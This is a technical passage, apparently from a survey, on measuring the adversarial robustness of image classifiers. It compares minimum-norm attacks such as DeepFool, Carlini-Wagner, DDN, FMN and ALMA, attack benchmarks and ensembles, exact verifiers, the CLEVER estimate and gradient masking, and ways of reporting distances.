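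In the first iteration the gradient is (2, 1), whose squared length is 5. The step is −(2.5/5)(2, 1) = (−1, −0.5), which leads to (0, 1). The score there is 1, so the label has not changed. In the second iteration the gradient is (0, 1) and the step is −(1/1)(0, 1) = (0, −1), which leads to (0, 0), where the score is 0. The two steps add up to (−1, −1.5), and the overshoot scales their sum to (−1.02, −1.53). The perturbed input is (−0.02, −0.03), where the score is about −0.03 and the label has changed.

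DeepFool's distance is the length of that perturbation, 1.84. This is 6% too large, since the nearest point on the parabola is about (0.243, −0.059), at a distance of 1.733. The overshoot accounts for 2%, and the rest comes from the path the algorithm took. The first step used the slope at x₁ = 1, which is steeper in the x₁ direction than near the boundary, so it went too far to the left, and the algorithm never corrects this. The first linear estimate, 2.5/√5 ≈ 1.12, is too small, and a linear estimate is not a bound in either direction until someone has checked that the label changes.

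With two classes, DeepFool is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function is zero. Newton's method doesn't necessarily find the nearest zero, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation. In their experiments it usually needed fewer than three iterations.

"DeepFool: A Simple and Accurate Method to Fool Deep Neural Networks" compares DeepFool with Szegedy and colleagues' method and with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step that changes every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. The table gives the average ratio of the perturbation's ℓ2 norm to the image's ℓ2 norm.

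| Network and data | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Szegedy and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – |

The fast gradient sign method needs a perturbation with the same ℓ2 norm as the image to fool LeNet on MNIST. DeepFool needs one a fifth as large, and on GoogLeNet its perturbations are about 25 times smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method. Part of the gap comes from the comparison, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one ε for a whole data set, the smallest that made the network misclassify 90% of the images. Easily fooled images therefore received much larger perturbations than they needed. The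 fast gradient sign method also changes every pixel by the same amount, which suits ℓ∞ rather than ℓ2. When they measured both methods in ℓ∞, the gap for LeNet on MNIST shrank from a factor of five to 2.6 (0.10 for DeepFool against 0.26).

DeepFool's main advantage over Szegedy and colleagues' method was speed. It took 110 milliseconds per MNIST image on LeNet, while their method took more than four seconds.

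Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also showed that a weak attack can distort conclusions about robustness. They trained the Network in Network model for a few more passes on images perturbed by the fast gradient sign method, then measured its robustness with both that method and DeepFool. The fast gradient sign measurements exaggerated the effect of this training and did not show the drop in robustness measured with DeepFool after the first pass.

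Three years later, DeepFool was weak compared with newer attacks. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) measured the robustness of two MNIST networks with DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and its own attack, DDN. One network was a well-known adversarially trained model by Madry and colleagues, and the other was the paper's own model, trained with DDN. The table shows the mean ℓ2 distance over successful attacks.

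| Attack | Madry and colleagues' network | DDN-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 4.96 | 3.94 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 2.08 | 2.52 |
| DDN | 1.84 | 2.49 |
| Smallest of the three for each input | 1.69 | 2.45 |

DeepFool's mean for the first network is almost three times the value in the last row, even though it leaves out the 8% of images on which DeepFool failed. DeepFool's means also rank the networks in the wrong order. An upper bound can be loose by very different amounts on different networks, so a weak attack is unreliable even for comparing the robustness of two networks.

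### Three ways to search for a smaller perturbation

Later attacks keep searching after the label first changes. They all have to keep the perturbation small while making sure that the label changes, and these two aims conflict.

Penalty methods combine the aims in a single objective. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack minimises

‖r‖₂² + c·h(x + r)

where h is positive as long as the label has not changed and zero afterwards, and the weight c sets the balance. In the parabola example, h is the score x₁² + x₂ when that is positive. With c = 3, the minimum is at (0.25, 0), where the score is still 0.0625 and the label is unchanged. For any c above about 3.12, the minimum is the nearest boundary point itself, and the distance is the correct 1.733.

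A very large c works badly in practice. The attack minimises by gradient descent, a series of small downhill steps, and with a large c the early steps lower h as fast as possible while ignoring the distance. The search then ends at a label change that is farther away than necessary. Carlini and Wagner use a binary search to find the smallest c that still changes the label, running the whole optimisation again for each value. The best c differs greatly between inputs. For MNIST digits, Rony and colleagues found that it ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000.

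The choice of h also matters. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions, and the worst produced perturbations about three times as large, on average, as the best. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, was one of the poor choices, though earlier work had favoured it. Its gradient is tiny near a confidently classified image (about 2⁻²⁰ in their tests) and grows to about 2⁻¹ near the boundary, so no single c suits the whole search. The difference between two classes' scores changes much more evenly, and most later attacks use it or a rescaled version of it.

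Carlini and Wagner's attack is accurate but slow. In Rony and colleagues' tests on MNIST, it computed about 54,000 gradients per batch of images and found perturbations with a mean size of 1.396. DDN came within 5% of that size using 100 gradients. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Carlini and Wagner's attack took over 35 hours, while DDN took less than ten minutes and found smaller perturbations on average (0.38 against 0.47).

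DDN ("decoupled direction and norm") drops the penalty and controls the size of the perturbation directly. It starts with a radius of 1. In each iteration, it takes a step along the gradient to make the original label less likely, then rescales the perturbation so that its length equals the radius. The radius shrinks by 5% if the previous point changed the label and grows by 5% otherwise. The gradient steps improve the direction, while the changes in radius move the point back and forth across the decision boundary. The attack returns the smallest label-changing perturbation it found.

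In the parabola example, DDN could start from DeepFool's radius of 1.84. A 5% cut gives 1.75, which is still large enough if the direction is right. The next cut gives 1.66, which is below the minimum of 1.733, so no direction works and the radius has to grow. One cut followed by one increase multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the oscillation slowly refines the estimate.

DDN works only in ℓ2, because rescaling every perturbation to a fixed length hampers the search in other norms. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ with an attack called FMN, which makes two main changes. FMN shrinks perturbations that exceed the radius and leaves shorter ones as they are. It also needs no starting value for the radius. Until the label first changes, FMN sets the radius to the current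 size of the perturbation plus a linear estimate of the remaining distance, the same estimate that DeepFool uses. After that, the radius grows or shrinks by a percentage that declines over the run, so that the search settles down.

Boundary attacks such as Croce and Hein's FAB also search for the smallest perturbation, but do so by moving along the decision boundary towards the point closest to x. They can converge in few steps, but each step requires solving a smaller optimisation problem.

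Augmented Lagrangian and primal-dual methods also use a penalty, but they adjust its weight during a single run. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) introduced ALMA, which updates the weight after every step. ALMA raises the weight while the label is unchanged and lowers it once the label has changed, so it needs no outer search. Without smoothing, the weight fluctuates and disrupts the search for a small perturbation, so ALMA averages it over recent steps. On one MNIST digit, this averaging reduced the final distance from 2.13 to 1.71. The method does not depend on the geometry of a particular norm, and it also works with measures of how different two images look to people.

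PDPGD and its simpler ℓ2 version, PDGD, use a similar scheme. Matyasko and Chau (2021) describe the attack as a game between two players, one choosing the perturbation and the other choosing how heavily to penalise an unchanged label. PDPGD also handles norms that don't suit gradient descent. For instance, the gradient of a perturbation's ℓ0 size is zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show which coordinates to restore to their original values. PDPGD first takes a gradient step that ignores the norm, then applies a "proximal" step that reduces the norm by a fixed rule.

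For ℓ1, the rule moves every coordinate towards zero by a set amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.2, the perturbation (0.5, −0.1, 0.3) becomes (0.3, 0, 0.1). For ℓ0, the rule zeroes coordinates whose magnitude is below a threshold and leaves the others unchanged. With a threshold of 0.2, the same perturbation becomes (0.5, 0, 0.3).

### Scoring attacks against the best of a pool

Papers that introduce an attack nearly always report that it beats its predecessors, but they use different networks, settings and amounts of computation. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions. They counted each forward or backward pass through the network as one query and stopped every attack at 2,000 queries per input, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. Some attacks maximise the error within a fixed perturbation size,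 so for these they added a search for the smallest size at which the attack succeeds.

Nobody knows the true Δ(x) for these networks, so Cinà and colleagues used the best available substitute. For each input, they took the smallest distance that any attack in the pool had found. They then scored each attack by how close it came to this per-input minimum. Scionis and colleagues call the score the Attack Optimality Index. Both papers define it through the area under the robustness curve, but for correctly classified inputs it comes to the same as

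index = (E − mean of the attack's distances) / (E − mean of the pool's smallest distances)

where E is the largest of the pool's smallest distances, and any distance above E, including a failure, counts as E. Suppose the pool's smallest distances for four inputs are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.55, so E is 1.0. An attack that returns 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4 has a mean of 0.65 after the last value is cut to 1.0. Its index is 0.35/0.45, or 78%.

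Without the cut, the attack's own mean is 0.75, which is 36% too large. So the index does not measure the percentage error in the mean distance, which can be larger than a high score suggests. If E is five times the mean of the smallest distances, an attack with an index of 99% overstates that mean by at least 4%.

On CIFAR-10, the best attack in ℓ0 was σ-zero, which was designed for that norm and had an average index of 98.4% over five networks. PDPGD led in ℓ1 with 93.2%. DDN and APGD, a fixed-size attack that adjusts its own step length, tied for first in ℓ2 with 92.9%. A version of APGD that aims at several wrong classes in turn led in ℓ∞ with 97.6%. No attack reached 100% in any norm, so even the best ones missed some smaller perturbations that other attacks found. DeepFool was among the worst, with scores between 32% and 47% depending on the norm and the software. It stops at the first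 label change and so left most of its permitted queries unused, with one ℓ2 version making about 500 of the 2,000 allowed.

Scores depended on an attack's implementation as much as on its algorithm. The original implementation of APGD scored 90.9% in ℓ1, while the version in the ART software library scored 26% because it started from five random points instead of one and ran out of queries before it could try smaller perturbations. On ImageNet, the original code scored only 36.2% in ℓ2, against 95.9% for another library's version with a different default loss. Cinà and colleagues also found implementations that crashed on certain inputs. Naming only the attack therefore doesn't fully specify how a paper measured robustness.

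Nearly all the top attacks rescale the gradient so that step length does not depend on how steep the loss is, and they shorten their steps as the run goes on.

### Dividing a query budget among attacks

If different attacks do best on different inputs, a user with a limited query budget should run several and keep the smallest distance for each input. Splitting the budget equally would waste queries on attacks that rarely find a smaller distance. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published a method for dividing the budget.

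The pool contained seven attacks: σ-zero, FMN, DDN, ALMA, PDGD, PDPGD and a new version of APGD that adapts its radius much as FMN does. Most could restart from five random points, and all could target each of the nine most likely wrong classes. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries. The allocation algorithm starts with no queries assigned. At each step, it compares increases to each run's allowance in multiples of 100 queries and picks the one that adds most to the average index per extra query. It stops when the total reaches 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per input.

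Scionis and colleagues tested the method on 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 inputs per model. They used 17 of the models to choose the allocations and the other 13 to check whether those allocations would work on new models. The average index differed by less than 0.4 percentage points between the two groups.

The baseline was AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that most published evaluations use. It tests one perturbation size at a time and doesn't return minimal distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten sizes for each model and interpolated between the results. The table covers the 13 held-out models. Its last two columns count the models on which the 12,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack, first on the index and then on robust accuracy at the usual perturbation size.

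| Norm | Mean index, 4,000 queries | Mean index, 12,000 queries | Ensemble at least as good on the index | At least as good at the customary size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.83% | 98.94% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 98.83% | 99.56% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.29% | 99.57% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The comparison on the index somewhat favours the ensembles, because the smallest distances that define 100% come from the same pool the ensembles are drawn from. AutoAttack was built for the comparison at a single perturbation size, which therefore favours it, but its average lead there in ℓ∞ was only 0.2 percentage points. For measuring ρ_adv, which requires a distance for every input, the ensembles are better in ℓ1 and ℓ2, and the two are about equally accurate in ℓ∞.

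The best single attack may not belong in the best ensemble, because an attack improves an ensemble only on inputs where it finds a smaller perturbation than all the others. DDN tied for first place in ℓ2 in AttackBench, but the ℓ2 ensembles gave it no queries and relied on PDGD, ALMA and APGD instead.

An index of 100% means only that no attack in the pool found a smaller perturbation. If every attack misses the same nearby part of the boundary, the pool's smallest distances are too large and the index does not show it. Adding a better attack would lower the scores of all the others, even though they had not changed. The risk is greatest for networks whose gradients are misleading or do not exist, because every attack in Scionis and colleagues' pool follows gradients. They state that their method does not evaluate such defences faithfully.

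### Choosing the settings

The user chooses the norm first, because it determines which attacks are suitable. An attack should minimise the same norm that the user reports. On LeNet, for example, the fast gradient sign method looked about twice as bad relative to DeepFool in ℓ2 as in ℓ∞. The user also has to decide which label to give the attack. Most implementations expect the true label and return a distance of zero for an input that the network already misclassifies. Measuring ρ_adv as defined here requires the predicted label instead.

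The results above favour using at least two attacks from different families, in implementations that have done well in a benchmark. The code should return the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run. Cinà and colleagues note that many implementations return the last perturbation instead, which can be larger or may not change the label.

Each attack also has its own settings. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists the required confidence in the wrong label, the step size, the number of search steps for c, the number of iterations in each search step, and the initial c. The required confidence should be zero when measuring distance, since a higher value pushes the input beyond the boundary.

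Poor attack settings can make the measured distance far too large. Pintor and colleagues ran FAB in ℓ1 on Madry and colleagues' MNIST network with several settings. The median distance was 3.08 when they kept the best result for each image, but 225.7 when they used a single setting for all images. For FMN, the medians were 2.95 and 4.18. An attack that is less sensitive to its settings is useful when it won't be tuned for each input.

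Extra steps matter less once an attack has converged, but how many steps that takes depends on the network. Increasing DDN from 100 to 1,000 steps lowered the mean distance by about 2% on an ordinary MNIST network and 6% on ImageNet. FMN often came within 10% of its final distance after 10 to 30 queries, but it needed several hundred in ℓ1 on two of the robust MNIST networks. Plotting the mean distance against the number of steps shows whether the distance has stopped falling.

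Restarts reduce the risk that a search settles on a perturbation that isn't the smallest. Targeting particular classes also reduces this risk, because the nearest boundary may belong to a class that an untargeted search never approaches. In the 12,000-query ensembles, restarts and targeted runs used between 72% and 85% of all queries, depending on the norm. They help only if each run is long enough to converge, as the failure of ART's five-start APGD shows.

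The total number of queries is the number per input multiplied by the number of inputs, so 12,000 queries on each of 1,000 images means 12 million passes through the network. A user can reject a weak model before running them all, because more queries can only lower the smallest distance found. Scionis and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 models in ℓ∞. After 4,000 queries per input, one model's robust accuracy was already below the other's 12,000-query result at every perturbation size, so its remaining 8,000 queries could not have changed the ranking.

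## Checking whether the computed distance is too large

The distance an attack finds is an upper bound on Δ(x). Checking how much too large it could be requires a lower bound, a radius within which no perturbation changes the predicted label. Δ(x) lies between the two bounds, and its average lies between their averages over the same inputs. If the lower bounds average 0.030 and the attack's distances average 0.042, the attack's average is at most 40% larger than the true average.

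### Exact distances for small networks

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a perturbation size. It either proves that no perturbation up to that size changes the label or returns one that does. Binary search with a verifier narrows the range that contains the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. If an attack has found a perturbation of size 0.064, the range starts as 0 to 0.064. The verifier tests 0.032, and the result either raises the lower bound to 0.032 or lowers the upper bound to 0.032 or less. Each check at least halves the range, so six checks leave it no wider than 0.001.

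In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used this method to test Carlini and Wagner's attack. They trained a network with 72 hidden units on MNIST, and a second version with adversarial training. For each of ten digits, they searched for the smallest perturbation that produced each of the nine wrong labels, for a total of 90 searches per network and norm. Δ(x) is the smallest of a digit's nine distances. The table covers the searches that finished before the time limit.

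| Network and norm | Searches finished | Attack's mean | Exact mean | Average improvement on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The attack was fairly accurate on average, but in many cases the exact minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's distance. The errors clustered by image. For one digit, a nine, the exact distances were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's. Carlini and colleagues traced the worst cases to gradient descent, which first moved away from the nearest label change and then converged on a more distant one. Starting the attack a small step towards the exact solution fixed this, but starting it from random points hardly helped, so more restarts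 would not have revealed the error.

On the 35 ℓ∞ searches that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the mean distance found by the attack from 0.042 to 0.18, and the exact mean distance from 0.039 to 0.165. Both increased a little over fourfold, so the attack's errors barely affected the comparison here. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, adversarial training reduced the exact distance.

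An exact mean can be misleading if it covers only the finished searches. For the ordinary network in ℓ∞, the attack's mean was 0.042 on the 38 finished searches but 0.063 on all 90, so the verifier finished mostly where the distances were short.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, compute the minimum in a single optimisation. A mixed-integer program is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The linear layers of a network fit this form directly. A ReLU with input z and output y = max(z, 0) also needs a switch a, which is either 0 or 1, and known limits l ≤ z ≤ u:

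y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

Suppose l = −2 and u = 3. If z = 1, then a must be 1, because a = 0 would require y to be both at least 1 and at most 0. With a = 1, the constraints force y = 1. If z = −1, then a must be 0 and y = 0. The constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly. The solver minimises the size of the perturbation, subject to all the ReLU constraints and the requirement that the label changes.

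In the worst case the solver has to try both settings of every switch, but many units need no switch because their input cannot change sign within the region being searched. A network's size is therefore a poor guide to how long verification takes. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with 4,804 ReLUs each, checking both at an ℓ∞ size of 0.1. One came from a training method designed to make proofs easier. On average only 121 of its units needed a switch, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image. The other came from ordinary adversarial training. It had 546 such units, and the solver took 136 seconds per image.

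Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 makes the problem much easier to solve, but the answer becomes a lower bound. In the example above, z = 0 with a = 0.4 would allow y to be anything up to 1.2, although the real ReLU outputs 0. The relaxed network allows every output the real one can produce, plus others, so its smallest label-changing perturbation is never larger than the real network's. The bound can be loose. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified ℓ∞ lower bound was less than half the exact minimum, and the gap widened with depth. A bound that loose could not show that an attack was within a factor of two of the minimum, even if the attack had found the minimum exactly.

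They also counted what a standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), missed. PGD takes repeated gradient steps while staying within a fixed perturbation size. The table covers four MNIST networks of the same design, each trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of the size in its row. The error rates include images that the network mislabels without any perturbation, but the last column excludes them.

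| ℓ∞ size | Error rate under PGD | Exact error rate | Share of vulnerable images that PGD found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |

PGD was most likely to miss an image whose exact distance was close to the permitted size.

### What verifiers can handle now

Developers of verifiers compare their tools in a yearly competition. α,β-CROWN came first among seven tools in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). It won again in 2026 against twelve others, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by finding a counterexample.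 The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108.

The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters and classifies ImageNet photographs, but some of the 18 problems for that network allow changes to only one pixel. The networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two collections of small photographs, have between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. The two vision transformers, a type of network that is harder to verify, have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, and the permitted ℓ∞ change is 1/255. The proposers chose many of the problems because they are difficult, so the share solved can't be used to estimate the share that would be solved on an ordinary test set.

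For one benchmark, its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on a complete test set of 10,000 images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The networks had been trained to be easy to certify, but α,β-CROWN still ran out of time on between 1.3% and 14.3% of the images. Each run tested only one perturbation size. Finding Δ(x) by binary search would take several runs per image, and the hardest runs would be at sizes close to Δ(x).

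Verifiers have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 results from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked the required counterexample, and one such result from the winner. An attack also provides a check on the verifier, because a correct lower bound can never exceed the size of a perturbation that changes the label.

A practical compromise for a large network is to verify a small one trained in the same way and measure how far the attack's distance is above the exact minimum. Carlini and colleagues recommend this for testing defences. It can expose a bad attack or a bad defence, but it doesn't guarantee that the error will be the same on the large network.

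### A lower bound from the fastest rate of change

A lower bound also follows from how quickly the scores can change. As in DeepFool, let g_k(x) = f_c(x) − f_k(x) be the gap between the scores of the predicted label c and a rival class k. The label can't change to k until this gap has fallen to zero. Let L_k be the length of the steepest gradient of g_k anywhere within a distance R of x, which is called the local Lipschitz constant. Along a straight path from x to x + r, the gap shrinks by at most L_k per unit of distance, so

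g_k(x + r) ≥ g_k(x) − L_k·‖r‖

As long as the right-hand side is positive, class k can't overtake c. Taking the rival that could overtake soonest gives

Δ(x) ≥ the smaller of R and the minimum over k ≠ c of g_k(x)/L_k

For norms other than ℓ2, the gradient's length is its ℓq norm, as in the formula for linear classifiers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves the bound for smooth networks and extends it to networks with ReLUs. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the bound equals the exact distance when R is large enough.

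In the parabola example, where the boundary is curved, the exact distance is 1.733 and DeepFool found 1.84. The score at the input (1, 1.5) is 2.5, and the gradient (2x₁, 1) is largest at the point of the ball with the largest x₁, which is 1 + R. With R = 0.7, L is √(4 × 1.7² + 1) ≈ 3.54, and 2.5/3.54 ≈ 0.71. The lower bound is the smaller of R and this ratio, so Δ(x) lies between 0.7 and 1.84. With R = 5, L rises to about 12 and the lower bound falls to 0.21, because the larger ball includes steeper slopes that the path to the boundary never crosses.

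Using the curvature as well can tighten the bound. In this example, the gradient at the input has length √5 ≈ 2.24, and its length grows by at most 2 per unit of distance. At distance t from the input, the score is therefore at least 2.5 − 2.24t − t², which stays positive until t ≈ 0.82. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) derives the general formula for twice-differentiable networks, a class that excludes networks with ReLUs.

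### CLEVER and the dispute over it

For a real network, finding L_k means searching a ball with thousands of dimensions for its steepest point. Weng and colleagues estimate it instead, in a method called CLEVER. For one image and one rival class:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball around the image and compute the length of the gradient of g_k at each.
2. Keep the largest of the 1,024 lengths, and repeat the process for 500 batches.
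3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of largest values, gives this distribution for maxima that have a finite upper limit.
4. Use the fitted upper limit as L_k, and divide g_k(x) by it.

With these settings, CLEVER needs 512,000 gradients for each image and rival class, far more than the 12,000 queries of the largest attack ensemble described earlier. Its score doesn't depend on any attack, but it is an estimate. If the steepest places in the ball are rare, the samples can miss them, which makes L_k too small and the score too large. This can happen even when the fit to the sampled maxima is good.

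Weng and colleagues' own results include scores that can't be lower bounds. They compared CLEVER with Carlini and Wagner's attack in ℓ2 on eleven networks. For most networks, the average score was below the attack's average distance, as a lower bound should be. But for a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average score was 0.599 and the attack's average distance was 0.262 when the target was the second-most-likely class. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the score exceeded the attack's distance for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class, though Weng and colleagues describe those differences as fairly small. On two other ImageNet networks, this happened for at most 4% of images.

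In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and constructed a case in which CLEVER fails completely. Every pixel is rounded to one of 255 levels before it reaches a network with no defence. The network behaves almost exactly as before and is just as easy to fool. But its output is now flat everywhere except at jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero. CLEVER then treats the network as constant and gives it the highest possible score.

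The theory behind CLEVER doesn't cover functions that jump, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. The theory then applies, but if the ramps are narrow enough, almost certainly no sample will land on one. Numerical rounding can unintentionally have the same effect, for example when a unit saturates and its gradient becomes exactly zero. CLEVER doesn't detect this, so a high score can mean either that the network is robust or that the estimate failed.

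In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng and colleagues reply that CLEVER is meant for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can ignore the rounding step when computing gradients, since rounding barely changes the image. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network, adding either a step that cut each colour from 8 bits to 3 or one that applied JPEG compression. With the second-most-likely class as the target, the average score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with fewer bits and 0.115 with compression. Neither step produced a falsely high score. They add that CLEVER uses the network's scores from before its final step, which saturates easily, and that when many points are sampled, some are likely to fall outside a small flat region around the image.

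The reply deals with the staircase and any other masking step the user knows about, but not with the silent failures. The CLEVER score also remains an estimate, not a bound, and the scores above the attack's distances came from networks with no rounding step. CLEVER is useful for spotting a suspicious gap between its score and an attack's distance, but the lower end of a bracket must be a proven bound.

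### Signs of gradient masking

Goodfellow attributes both CLEVER's failures and those of ordinary attacks to gradient masking. A network masks its gradients when adversarial perturbations exist but the gradients are no use for finding them, being zero, noisy or pointing in the wrong direction. This can be deliberate or accidental. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of the defences accepted at one machine-learning conference that year relied on gradient masking.

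If random noise smaller than the attack's perturbation changes the label, the computed distance is certainly too large, because it is meant to be the size of the smallest perturbation that does so. This check needs only forward passes through the network, but it catches only large overestimates, since random noise normally has to be much larger than an adversarial perturbation to change the label.

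Another sign that the computed distance is too large is that an attack that doesn't use gradients finds smaller perturbations than one that does. Gradient-free attacks typically try random changes and keep the ones that help. An attack that can also use gradients should do at least as well for the same effort. If it does worse, either the gradients are misleading or the attack is badly set up.

If adding steps or restarts keeps reducing the distances, the cause is more ambiguous. The attack may have been too short, in which case the distances level off once it runs for longer. If restarts help a great deal, this suggests masking close to the original image, because a random starting point lies outside the masked region.

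When any of these signs appears, the user can first look for a step that rounds, compresses or saturates, then replace its gradient with that of a smooth approximation, as Weng and colleagues did, and run the attack again. The absence of all three signs is weaker evidence, because random starting points did not reveal the errors that Carlini and colleagues found.

### Scores computed without an attack

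Some recent scores avoid both attacks and gradients. Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, propose one that needs only the network's outputs for ordinary test inputs. They take a vector of outputs from a late layer for each input and group the vectors by predicted label. IntraD is the average distance from a vector to the centre of its group, and InterD is the average distance from the group centres to their common centre. The score is

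RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD)

If InterD is 4 and IntraD is 2, RDI is 0.5. Tight, well-separated groups give a score close to 1. RDI took 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 133 seconds for a PGD attack.

RDI is computed from distances between outputs, whereas Δ(x) is a distance between inputs. Dividing every input by ten and multiplying the first layer's weights by ten leaves the outputs and RDI unchanged but makes every Δ(x) ten times smaller. RDI can therefore at most rank networks that take the same inputs, and whether it ranks them correctly has to be tested experimentally.

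Song and colleagues tested RDI on five image collections, with six or seven networks for each. In every collection, RDI ranked the networks in the same order as their average resistance to four attacks. It was also higher for almost all adversarially trained networks than for their ordinary counterparts. But the researchers measured each attack's success at a fixed perturbation size and did not compare RDI with exact or approximate minimal distances.

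The attacks also look weak. On CIFAR-10 they could change each pixel by up to 0.1, about three times the usual limit, yet their average success rate on ordinary networks was only 75% to 91%. In Weng and colleagues' tests, a similar gradient attack fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on every image with an average ℓ∞ change of 0.018. Song and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.025 from its starting value. The one attack that used no gradients succeeded more often than PGD on all 18 networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a similar set of clothing pictures) and CIFAR-10. The agreement may therefore mean only that RDI predicts which networks are harder for weak attacks to fool. Comparing RDI with exact distances on networks small enough for a verifier would be a better test.

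## Turning many distances into one comparable number

An attack or a verifier returns one distance per input, so a test set of 1,000 images yields 1,000 distances. They are easy to average, but it is harder to tell whether the average is large, or larger than another paper's, because papers use different units and very different sets of distances can have the same mean.

### Units

Fawzi and colleagues average the ℓ2 distance itself, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide it by the norm of the input, and Szegedy and colleagues divide it by √d. The table converts an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 for a 32 by 32 colour image whose pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5. The norm of this image is 0.5 × √3,072 ≈ 27.7.

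| Scale | Formula | Pixels from 0 to 1 | Pixels from 0 to 255 | Enlarged to 64 by 64, pixels from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw distance | ‖r‖₂ | 0.5 | 127.5 | 1.0 |
| Relative to the input | ‖r‖₂/‖x‖₂ | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Root mean square | ‖r‖₂/√d | 0.009 | 2.3 | 0.009 |

The last column assumes that enlarging the image copies each pixel into a block of four, and that the classifier first averages each block. The smallest perturbation then applies each original change to all four copies, which doubles its length. Raw distances are therefore not directly comparable across resolutions, but the other two scales correct for the number of pixels.

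The relative distance depends on which pixel value counts as zero, and many networks change this by subtracting an average brightness from their inputs. Suppose half the pixels of an image are 0.25 and half are 0.75, so their root mean square is 0.56. Subtracting 0.5 from every pixel does not change the distance to the boundary but reduces the root mean square to 0.25, so the relative distance more than doubles.

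A published mean relative distance can't be converted exactly to another scale without the norm of each image. If two images have norms of 10 and 30 and both are at distance 1 from the decision boundary, the mean relative distance is 0.067, but dividing the mean distance by the mean norm gives 0.05. Converting between the raw and root mean square scales is exact because √d is the same for every image.

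Distances can be converted from one norm to another only for linear classifiers. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) proves that changing the norm multiplies all of a linear classifier's distances by the same factor. With weights (3, 4), for example, every ℓ∞ distance is 5/7 of the ℓ2 distance. For a neural network the factor varies from input to input, so finding the ℓ∞ mean requires running an ℓ∞ attack.

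### The distance to another class as a yardstick

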